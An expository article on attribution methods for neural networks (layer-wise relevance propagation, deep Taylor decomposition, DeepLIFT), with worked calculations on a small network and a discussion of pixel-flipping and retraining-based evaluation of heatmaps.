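# Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition

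## Attribution before 2015 and the basic terms

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT explain individual predictions of a neural network. Each method starts from the network's score for one input, such as the score for "dog" on a photograph, and works backward through the layers to divide that score among the parts of the input. Researchers in Berlin and at Stanford introduced them between 2015 and 2017, mostly for image classifiers and models that process DNA sequences.

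The general problem is called attribution, and it predates all three methods. Two approaches were already common by 2015. One takes the derivative of the output with respect to the input, and the other deletes part of the input and measures how the output changes. Both are still in use, and both are easiest to understand on a network small enough to compute by hand.

### Neurons, scores and heatmaps

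A neuron computes a weighted sum. It multiplies the value of each neuron in the layer below by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products, adds a constant, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron $k$ then has the value, or activation,

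$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer below, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias. Training fixes the weights and biases. Attribution comes afterwards and leaves them alone.

A classifier has one output neuron per class, and the value of that neuron is the class score. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret the score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. A final function, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods mostly work on the score before this step, for two reasons. First, a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep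 Inside Convolutional Networks*, used unnormalised scores when they searched for images typical of a class. Second, probabilities cannot exceed 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, illustrate the problem with a model that adds two inputs and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. With both inputs at zero, the probability is 0.5. If one input is 100, the probability is practically 1, and that input gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If the second input is also 100, the probability barely moves, so each input gets only 0.25. If attribution uses the sum before the sigmoid, each input of 100 gets 100 in both cases.

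The relevance of an input or a neuron is the share of the score that a propagation method assigns to it. A heatmap shows the relevances of all inputs, usually with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. The inputs need not be pixels. Samek and colleagues describe a small network that predicts low compressive strength for a sample of concrete. The sample's low cement content and young age count towards that prediction, and its large quantity of blast furnace slag counts against it.

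### A network to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \qquad f = 3h_1 - h_2.$$

For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, the first hidden neuron has the value $2 - 1 = 1$ and the second has the value $-1 + 2 = 1$. The output to be explained is $3 - 1 = 2$.

Attribution asks how much each input contributed to it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, put the question as a sum: find numbers $R_d$, one per input, such that

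$$f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d,$$

where a positive $R_d$ is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. For a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, there is hardly anything to find. Input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the only loose end is the bias. In the small network it's harder, because each input reaches the output by two routes and each route passes through a ReLU that may be on or off.

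### The gradient

The derivative of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. The gradient is the list of all these derivatives. In the small network, $x_1$ affects the output through $h_1$ at the rate $3 \times 2 = 6$ and through $h_2$ at the rate $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$, so the derivative is 7. For $x_2$ the rates are $-1.5$ and $-1$, so the derivative is $-2.5$.

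Gradients had been used with some success to explain individual predictions before LRP existed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the gradient of the predicted class probability as an "explanation vector" for a single case. The sign of each entry shows whether the predicted probability would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly, and the size shows how strongly. They tested the method on a Gaussian process classifier (not a neural network) that uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten known toxic substructures ranked near the top. The five known to counteract toxicity had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

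The results for individual compounds are more interesting for attribution because they showed an exception that a single global ranking of features would have hidden. Epoxides, one of the toxic substructures, had positive gradients in almost all compounds that contained them, except in steroids, where the gradients were just below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides.

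Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks. They approximated the class score near a given image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. They then drew a "saliency map" of the absolute values of these weights, taking the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel. This requires one backward pass. The maps contain information about where objects are: a simple procedure built on them located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 46.4%, without training on object positions. The winner, which was trained on object positions, had an error of 29.9%.

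The gradient describes how modifying an input would change the output, so it is useful to a chemist who wants to know how to modify a compound. It does not explain where a score of 2 came from. Adding 100 to the output of the small network would leave both derivatives unchanged, even though there would be 100 more units of score to account for. Bach and colleagues state more generally that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there.

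Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare asking what would make a pictured car more or less of a car with asking what makes it a car. The gradient helps answer the first question. Montavon and colleagues also show that if each input's score is its squared derivative, a common choice, the scores sum to the squared length of the gradient. In the small network that sum is $49 + 6.25 = 55.25$, which is unrelated to the output of 2. Because the derivative contains no information about the size of the input, a feature absent from the image can still receive a large score.

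### Removing an input

The other old approach is to take something away. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and recorded the network's output each time. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the network's top answer became "tennis ball". Written as a formula, the score of input $i$ is

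$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i).$$

Removing one patch at a time gives about the most direct evidence possible, but it is slow because every patch needs its own run of the network. On the image network VGG-16, Samek and colleagues measured 2.4 such explanations per second, against 204 for LRP. The method also requires choosing what to put in place of the patch, since the network can react even to a grey square.

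In the small network, let "without" an input mean that the input is set to 0. Setting $x_1$ to 0 gives $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = 2$ and an output of $-2$, so the score drops by 4. Setting $x_2$ to 0 gives $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 0$ and an output of 6, so the score rises by 4 and the effect of $x_2$ is $-4$.

### Gradient times input

There is a cheap compromise. Multiply each derivative by the value of the input:

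$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient for each input by the input's value. An input scores high only if it is nonzero and the output is sensitive to it, and for a linear model the score is $w_i x_i$. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, credit Simonyan and colleagues with multiplying the gradient by the data, but the saliency map in Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 paper uses the derivative alone. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate extends the slope at the current point in a straight line to zero.

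For the small network this gives $7 \times 1 = 7$ and $-2.5 \times 2 = -5$.

| Input | Value | Derivative | Gradient times input | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | −2.5 | −5 | −4 |
| Sum | | | 2 | 0 |

The two columns on the right disagree even in a network with only two hidden neurons, because of the ReLU. As $x_1$ falls from 1, the output falls with slope 7 until $x_1$ reaches 0.5, where $h_1$ switches off and the slope becomes 1. The true drop is therefore $3.5 + 0.5 = 4$, while the straight line gives 7. Similarly, $h_2$ switches off at $x_2 = 1$, and the slope in $x_2$ goes from $-2.5$ to $-1.5$.

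Both columns are calculated correctly, and both show that $x_1$ raised the score and $x_2$ lowered it. In one column $x_1$ mattered more than $x_2$, while in the other they mattered equally. The network alone can't determine which comparison is right, because the answer depends on how we define a contribution.

### Conservation and faithfulness

Gradient times input has one property that the removal effects lack: its values sum to 2, the output. Montavon and colleagues, in their 2015 paper, call a heatmap conservative if

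$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x)$$

for every input $x$. Bach and colleagues ask for more, namely that the relevances sum to the same total at every layer on the way down. The word conservation refers to this layer-by-layer property below. The removal effects sum to 0, even though setting both inputs to zero at once takes away the full score of 2, because the effect of deleting one input depends on whether the other is still there.

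Gradient times input conserves the score here because the network has no biases. Without them, doubling both inputs doubles the output, and Montavon and colleagues show in their 2017 tutorial that for ReLU networks of this kind the products sum exactly to the output. With biases, this is no longer guaranteed. If the output neuron had a bias of 0.5, the score would be 2.5, but the products would still be 7 and $-5$, so the remaining 0.5 would not be attributed to either input.

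Meaningless relevances can also satisfy conservation. Montavon and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that relevances would still sum to the score if one spread it evenly over all pixels or assigned all of it to the first pixel. In the small network, relevances of 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$ conserve the score but give all the credit to $x_2$, the input that lowered it.

That last heatmap lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is harder to check than conservation because nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare with. Samek and colleagues note that an expert could write such a list only by already understanding how the network decides. Instead, researchers usually remove inputs in order of relevance and observe how the output changes. How readable or sensible a heatmap looks to a person does not show whether it is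 faithful.

### The three methods in order

According to Montavon and colleagues' tutorial, Landecker and colleagues had already proposed passing a prediction backward in shares for hierarchical networks. The version that spread was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published on 10 July 2015. Most of them worked in Berlin, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, the Technische Universität and the Charité hospital. They defined LRP by its conservation constraints and gave propagation rules, which are formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.

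Five of the six people who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation followed it in December 2015 with deep Taylor decomposition. The choice among possible propagation rules had been mostly heuristic, as they acknowledged, and they wanted to derive rules from a principle. They proposed applying a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and derivatives at a nearby point, to one neuron at a time.

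DeepLIFT came from a Stanford group working across computer science, biomedical informatics and genetics. Their first version appeared in 2016 and included a test on DNA sequences. DeepLIFT measures how far each neuron's activation lies from its activation on a neutral reference input, so an input can receive credit even where the gradient is zero. In April 2017, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje revised the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* and added an option to treat positive and negative contributions separately.

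## The first propagation rules, 2015

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. Different formulas can therefore give quite different heatmaps for the same prediction. The 2015 paper contains three, which researchers later called LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ.

### Messages and the proof of conservation

Relevance moves from the output towards the input in messages. Write $R_k$ for the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ for the message from $k$ to $j$, where $j$ is one of the neurons that feed $k$. The relevance of the output neuron is the score itself. For every other neuron there are two conditions. The messages that leave a neuron must sum to its relevance,

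$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k,$$

and the relevance of a neuron is the sum of the messages that arrive at it,

$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

Conservation follows in one line. Take the total relevance of the upper layer, replace each $R_k$ by its outgoing messages, and then group the same messages by the neuron they arrive at:

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k} = \sum_j R_j.$$

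Neighbouring layers therefore have the same total. The top layer's total is $f(x)$, so every layer's total is $f(x)$, down to the input.

The proof holds for messages of any size, so it also covers meaningless rules. In an example from Bach and colleagues, a rule divides the score of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. All the relevances then have the same sign as the score, so no input can count against a positive prediction. For the relevances to be sensible, the messages have to depend on what happened in the forward pass.

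### LRP-0

In the forward pass, neuron $j$ adds $a_j w_{jk}$ to the weighted sum of neuron $k$. LRP-0 sends the relevance back in the same proportions:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

The fractions sum to 1, so the first condition holds. On a linear model without a bias the rule returns $w_i x_i$, as it should.

The activation function does not appear in the formula. Bach and colleagues argue that the contributions $a_j w_{jk}$ are still a sensible measure for ReLU and for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh, an S-shaped function between −1 and 1), because both functions increase and map 0 to 0. The activation function affects the result indirectly, since it determines $a_k$ and therefore how much relevance $k$ gets from the layer above. LRP-0 needs no derivatives, so it works even for neurons whose output jumps.

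In the small network the output is $3 - 1 = 2$, with a contribution of 3 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$. The messages to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $\tfrac{3}{2}\times 2 = 3$ and $\tfrac{-1}{2}\times 2 = -1$. The contributions to $h_1$ are 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which sum to 1, so its relevance of 3 splits into 6 and −3. For $h_2$ the contributions are −1 and 2, so its relevance of −1 splits into 1 and −2. The message from $h_2$ to $x_1$ is positive because $x_1$ reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the score. The totals are $6 + 1 = 7$ for $x_1$ and $-3 - 2 = -5$ for $x_2$. Gradient times input gave the same two numbers because the two methods are equivalent in this example.

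The weakness of LRP-0 is that it divides each contribution to a neuron by the sum of the contributions, which can be close to zero. If the contributions are 1.01 and −1, their sum is 0.01, so LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into messages of 101 and −100. The messages still sum to 1, but they grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling.

### LRP-ε

The first repair is to keep the denominator away from zero. With $z_k$ for the weighted sum of neuron $k$ and a fixed number $\varepsilon > 0$, LRP-ε is

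$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k,$$

where the sign of zero counts as positive. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the messages in the example above shrink from 101 and −100 to about 9.2 and −9.1. They now sum to 0.09, though, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91% of the neuron's relevance. In general, a neuron without a bias passes on the fraction

$$\frac{|z_k|}{|z_k| + \varepsilon}$$

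of its relevance, and if ε is very large almost nothing is left.

In the small network with $\varepsilon = 1$, two thirds of the relevance passes through the output neuron, where $z = 2$, and half of that passes through the hidden neurons, where $z = 1$. The inputs receive 2.33 and −1.67, a total of 0.67 out of 2. Both values are exactly a third of what LRP-0 gives, because the two hidden neurons have the same weighted sum. In a larger network these sums vary, and ε most strongly reduces the relevance passing through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

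In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat this loss of relevance as useful. Relevance disappears where the contributions are weak or contradict each other, which makes the heatmap less noisy, but the remaining relevances no longer account for the whole score.

### LRP-αβ

The second repair separates positive contributions from negative ones, so that they can't cancel in a denominator. In the notation that most later papers use,

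$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} - \beta\,\frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\ \ \beta \ge 0.$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, and $(\cdot)^-$ does the reverse. The positive contributions share $\alpha R_k$ and the negative ones share $-\beta R_k$, which Montavon and colleagues call "counter-relevance". For the neuron with contributions of 1.01 and −1, setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ turns a relevance of 1 into messages of 2 and −1. These messages stay the same however closely the two contributions cancel.

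If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is zero divided by zero. Simply dropping that fraction makes the messages sum to $\alpha R_k$, which doubles the relevance at that neuron when $\alpha = 2$.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, relevance passes only along positive contributions. If the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, this is the z+ rule. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) also identifies it with the rule in Excitation Backprop, a method that another group published the same year.

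These are all the messages in the small network:

| | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output to $h_1$ | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Output to $h_2$ | −1 | −0.67 | −2 | 0 |
| $h_1$ to $x_1$ | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| $h_1$ to $x_2$ | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| $h_2$ to $x_1$ | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0 |
| $h_2$ to $x_2$ | −2 | −0.67 | −4 | 0 |
| **Relevance of $x_1$** | 7 | 2.33 | 10 | 2 |
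| **Relevance of $x_2$** | −5 | −1.67 | −8 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |

The setting $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ gives the tidiest answer but hides that $x_2$ lowered the score. The setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ shows this but inflates both numbers. The absolute relevances sum to 2 at the output, 6 in the hidden layer and 18 at the input. In wider networks, positive and negative messages partly cancel at the same neuron, which slows this growth.

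The sign of β differs between papers. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign between the two fractions and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ is the same as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the later convention, which requires $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Both conventions are still in use. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) uses $\alpha + \beta = 1$, while *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses $\alpha - \beta = 1$.

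The original version also allows positive values of β. Bach and colleagues use $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$ to illustrate their conservation formula. In the small network, this setting gives each input a relevance of 1. The sum is correct, but $x_2$ now appears as evidence for the class, because the positive β turns its negative contribution into positive relevance.

### Biases

The small network has no biases, but most real networks do. Bach and colleagues include the bias $b_k$ in the weighted sum $z_k$, and for LRP-0 the messages then satisfy

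$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k\left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right).$$

As with gradient times input, an output bias of 0.5 leaves 0.5 of the score of 2.5 unattributed, because the messages to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are still 3 and −1. With a bias of −0.5, the messages are the same but the score is 1.5, so the hidden layer's total relevance exceeds the score by 0.5. LRP-αβ has the same problem. It groups a positive bias with the positive contributions and a negative bias with the negative ones. These rules therefore strictly satisfy the first constraint only when there are no biases.

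Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the missing amount over the inputs if exact conservation is needed. Another option is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as the formulas in *EVO-LRP* do. With the bias of 0.5, LRP-0 then sends 3.75 to $h_1$ and −1.25 to $h_2$, which sum to 2.5. This restores conservation by assigning the bias's 0.5 to the neurons, although none of them contributed it.

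### The first heatmaps

Bach and colleagues defined LRP for bag-of-words image classifiers, which were still common in 2015, as well as for neural networks. A bag-of-words classifier describes many small regions of an image by their local texture and colour, records how closely these descriptions match a fixed vocabulary of typical patterns ("visual words"), and compares the totals with those of training images. LRP passes relevance back through the same stages. It divides the classifier's score among the visual words, each word's relevance among the local regions that matched it, and each region's relevance evenly among its pixels.

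They first tried this on artificial images where they knew what the classifier had to look for. The training tiles were 102 pixels square, labeled positive if they contained at least one polygon and negative if they contained only circles or nothing. The labels did not include the shapes' locations. On a test picture, pixels near polygons had positive relevance, pixels near circles had weakly negative relevance, and empty areas were close to zero.

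Photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 challenge were harder. The classifiers had to detect whether an object such as a bus, person, aeroplane or cat was present anywhere in the picture. In the published examples, faces and hands scored high for "person", but hair alone did not. For "aeroplane", blue sky seemed to contribute, and the tail consistently counted against the class. The "cat" classifier responded to fur, but also to wood and plaster of similar texture and colour. These observations come from a few pictures, with no count of how often each pattern occurs. They are still informative, because it would be hard to guess from an accuracy figure that a plane's tail counts against "aeroplane".

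The neural network experiments began with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One network, with two hidden layers of 400 tanh neurons, classified 98.25% of the test digits correctly. LRP-0 can produce a heatmap for the score of any class, including an incorrect class. When Bach and colleagues explained the score for "6" on an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit had positive relevance, but the arc at the top had negative relevance that outweighed it.

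In another set of experiments, they trained larger networks, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, on digits shifted by up to four pixels and with added noise. They also coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1. Under LRP-0, an input of 0 always gets zero relevance because it contributes nothing to any weighted sum, but with the new coding, blank paper could count as evidence. The gap at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for "4" and against "9", and the missing strokes on the left of a 3 were evidence for "3" and against "8". Networks with ReLU and with tanh neurons gave similar heatmaps. A ReLU network that they trained for 10,000 steps instead of a million spread its relevance over larger areas.

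The last demonstration used a 15-layer network that classified images into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge and came pre-trained with Caffe, an open-source software package. Bach and colleagues ran LRP on photographs from Wikimedia Commons without retraining the network. For a rooster, the comb and some of the feathers had high relevance. For a tabby cat, the fur did, and so did a patch of road that looked like fur. The heatmaps for two pictures of toilet paper were unclear, but the network had barely recognised the toilet paper.

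Bach and colleagues computed each heatmap with LRP-ε at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, LRP-ε at $\varepsilon = 100$, and LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in current notation. The small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while the large ε gave coarser heatmaps with less negative relevance. They suggest that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, though they checked this on only a small number of images. A large ε suppresses these neurons.

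LRP-αβ gave mostly positive heatmaps, which they attribute to the fixed ratio of one part negative to two parts positive relevance at each neuron. This can only be part of the explanation, because the ratio does not hold for the whole heatmap. In the small network, it is already 8 parts negative to 10 parts positive after two layers.

The choice of rule therefore changes how much evidence against a class a reader sees, and the constraints do not determine which explanation is right. In *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) describe LRP as a principle with multiple solutions. They released software for Caffe, Python and Matlab, and wrote the Python and Matlab versions so that users could easily modify the rules.

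### Local renormalisation layers

Some layers do not fit the rules at all. All three formulas need a neuron to be a function of a sum with one term per input. For max pooling, where a neuron outputs the largest of its inputs, it is enough to send all the relevance to the largest input. Local renormalisation, which was common in image networks at the time, is more awkward because it divides each neuron's value by a quantity that depends on its neighbours:

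$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are constants. The simplest option is to ignore the division and send all the relevance of $y_k$ to $x_k$. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, proposed a first-order Taylor expansion instead. They compared the actual input with one in which only neuron $k$ is active, and obtained

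$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}.$$

This is a sum with one term per neuron, so relevance can be divided among the neurons term by term. The term for $x_k$ has the same sign as $x_k$. When $x_k$ is positive, its neighbours get negative terms because they suppress $y_k$.

To compare the two treatments, Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the class score. A smaller area means the heatmap ranked important pixels higher. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the expansion reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with LRP-ε at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with LRP-αβ at $\beta = 1$. On ImageNet, the expansion with LRP-ε reduced the area by 26.84 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and by 35.84 at $\varepsilon = 1$,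 but increased it by 8.47 at $\varepsilon = 100$. With LRP-αβ, it hardly changed the area.

In the same test, with the expansion, LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 1$ did best on both ImageNet and MIT Places, a set of scene photographs. Both versions of LRP-αβ did worse than every version of LRP-ε. Yet in the same year Samek and colleagues, a group that included Binder, recommended $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for a wide range of networks and described the resulting heatmaps as sharp and "nice-looking".

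## Pixel-flipping tests and the limits of conservation, from 2015

LRP-0 and the z+ rule both conserve the score of the small network, but LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 7 and −5, while the z+ rule gives them 2 and 0. Conservation alone therefore can't determine which heatmap is better. In 2015, LRP's developers proposed comparing heatmaps by removing the inputs with the highest relevance and measuring how fast the score falls. Variants of this experiment are still widely used, and researchers disagree about how to run it.

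### Many heatmaps with the same sum

The two heatmaps disagree about whether $x_2$ counts against the class. Removing it raises the output, so LRP-0 has the direction right.

The rule that Bach and colleagues reject, which divides relevance by the absolute size of each contribution, does worse. At the output of the small network, the contributions of 3 and −1 turn the score of 2 into relevances of 1.5 for $h_1$ and 0.5 for $h_2$. One layer down, $x_1$ ends up with 1.17 and $x_2$ with 0.83. The sum is still 2, but $x_2$ now looks like evidence for the class. For a classifier of the form $f(x) = b + \sum_d \alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)$, where $\phi_d$ is any function of input $d$ and $V$ is the number of inputs, Bach and colleagues prefer

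$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + \alpha_d\,\phi_d(x_d).$$

This also conserves the score, and an input with a negative term gets negative relevance unless its share of the bias outweighs the term.

In the deep Taylor paper, Montavon and colleagues added a second requirement, positivity, which means that no relevance in the heatmap is below zero. They call a heatmap consistent if it is both conservative and positive. When the score is zero, a consistent heatmap must be zero everywhere, which rules out large positive and negative relevances that cancel. However, their two meaningless heatmaps, one that spreads the relevance evenly and one that puts it all on the first pixel, are both consistent. Requiring positivity also means assuming that no input counts against the class, which is false for $x_2$.

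Conservation is also not necessary for a useful heatmap. On the small network, LRP-ε loses part of the score, but its heatmap is identical to that of LRP-0 apart from the colour scale.

### Flipping pixels in handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues ran the first removal test on MNIST digits. They used their larger ReLU network, trained for a million steps, which classified 99.2% of digits correctly. They computed an LRP-0 heatmap for each digit's true class, then flipped pixels in a chosen order by multiplying their values by −1, which swapped white (−1) and black (1). They recorded the network's predictions, averaged over 1,011 threes and 983 fours.

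Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the prediction for the true class fall sharply, while starting with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero made it fall much more slowly. Averages over all ten digits showed the same pattern.

In another trial they flipped only blank pixels, again starting with the most relevant. The prediction for the true class still fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. The network relied on the blank paper, but a common test of heatmaps, whether they cover the object, would count any relevance there as an error.

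They also tested negative relevance by computing a heatmap for the wrong class "8" on each image of a three and flipping the most negative pixels first. Once they had flipped enough pixels, the network classified the threes as eights. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The altered images looked like a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately. This test would not work with the z+ rule, because its heatmaps mark no pixels as evidence against a class.

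Bach and colleagues described the analysis as semi-quantitative. They conceded that digits slightly favour their method, since networks learn them well and probably recognise them by features similar to those people use. The trial also did not compare LRP with any other explanation method, so it shows that the LRP ranking is informative but not that it is better than a ranking by gradient.

### Region perturbation

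Flipping works on MNIST because nearly every pixel is either black or white. Pixels in photographs have no such opposite, and as Bach and colleagues observe, a grey box may hide a flower but not a koala's grey fur. Samek, Binder and three colleagues (2015), all of whom had worked on the original LRP paper, generalised the test to photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*.

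Their procedure, region perturbation, divides an image into regions and orders them by relevance, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, with the most relevant first. A function $g$ removes the information in one region at a time:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big).$$

The score of the heatmap is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the network's output over all steps:

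$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over images. A heatmap that ranks important regions first makes the output drop early, so its AOPC is high. The area under the curve that Binder and colleagues used for local renormalisation layers measures the same thing with low values being good.

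Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images each from ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. They used the Caffe network for ImageNet and a classifier trained on MIT Places for both scene collections. In each image, they filled the 100 most relevant regions, each a square of 9 by 9 pixels, with random colours. These regions made up 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

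Samek and colleagues compared three LRP variants (ε = 0.01, ε = 100, and α = 2 with β = 1) with gradient heatmaps, deconvolution and a random order. Deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal backward through the network and discards its negative part at every ReLU. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of LRP-αβ. Deconvolution came second, and gradient heatmaps came last of the three methods, falling below the random order on SUN397. They published these results as curves relative to the random order, without a table of values, so the size of LRP's lead is hard to compare with later work.

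As a secondary measure, they used the file size of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts and should compress well. The LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kilobytes as PNG files, against 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for the gradient. This is weak evidence, because a heatmap that spread relevance evenly over all pixels would compress best.

### What the score measures

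In the small network, the AOPC depends on which input is removed first, where removing an input means setting it to zero. Removing $x_1$ and then $x_2$ changes the output from 2 to −2 to 0, so the AOPC is $(0 + 4 + 2)/3 = 2$. Removing $x_2$ first changes the output from 2 to 6 to 0, so the AOPC is $(0 - 4 + 2)/3 = -0.67$.

| Heatmap | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Removed first | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −5 | $x_1$ | 2 |
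| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | $x_1$ | 2 |
| Absolute contributions | 1.17 | 0.83 | $x_1$ | 2 |
| Everything on $x_2$ | 0 | 2 | $x_2$ | −0.67 |

The test identifies the last heatmap as faulty, which conservation did not. But it gives the other three the same score, including the one produced by the one-sign rule that Bach and colleagues reject, because AOPC depends only on how a heatmap orders the inputs. Conservation constrains only the sum of the relevances, not their order.

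A good pixel-flipping score shows that removing highly ranked inputs, in one particular way, lowers the tested network's output faster than removing others. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a convincing heatmap, but it does not show that an input with twice the relevance contributed twice as much. It also provides little evidence about negative relevance when the test stops after the top 15.7% of the image, as it did in the 2015 experiment.

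### Unnatural images and retraining

Samek and colleagues suggested that the gradient did poorly on SUN397 because those images lie outside the range of the classifier's training data, where its derivatives are unreliable. The same concern applies to the pixel-flipping test, because the classifier was not trained on photographs with a hundred squares of coloured noise. The output may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, even if the removed regions contained nothing important.

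Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

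Hooker and colleagues' alternative is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures that network's accuracy. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones lack. They trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

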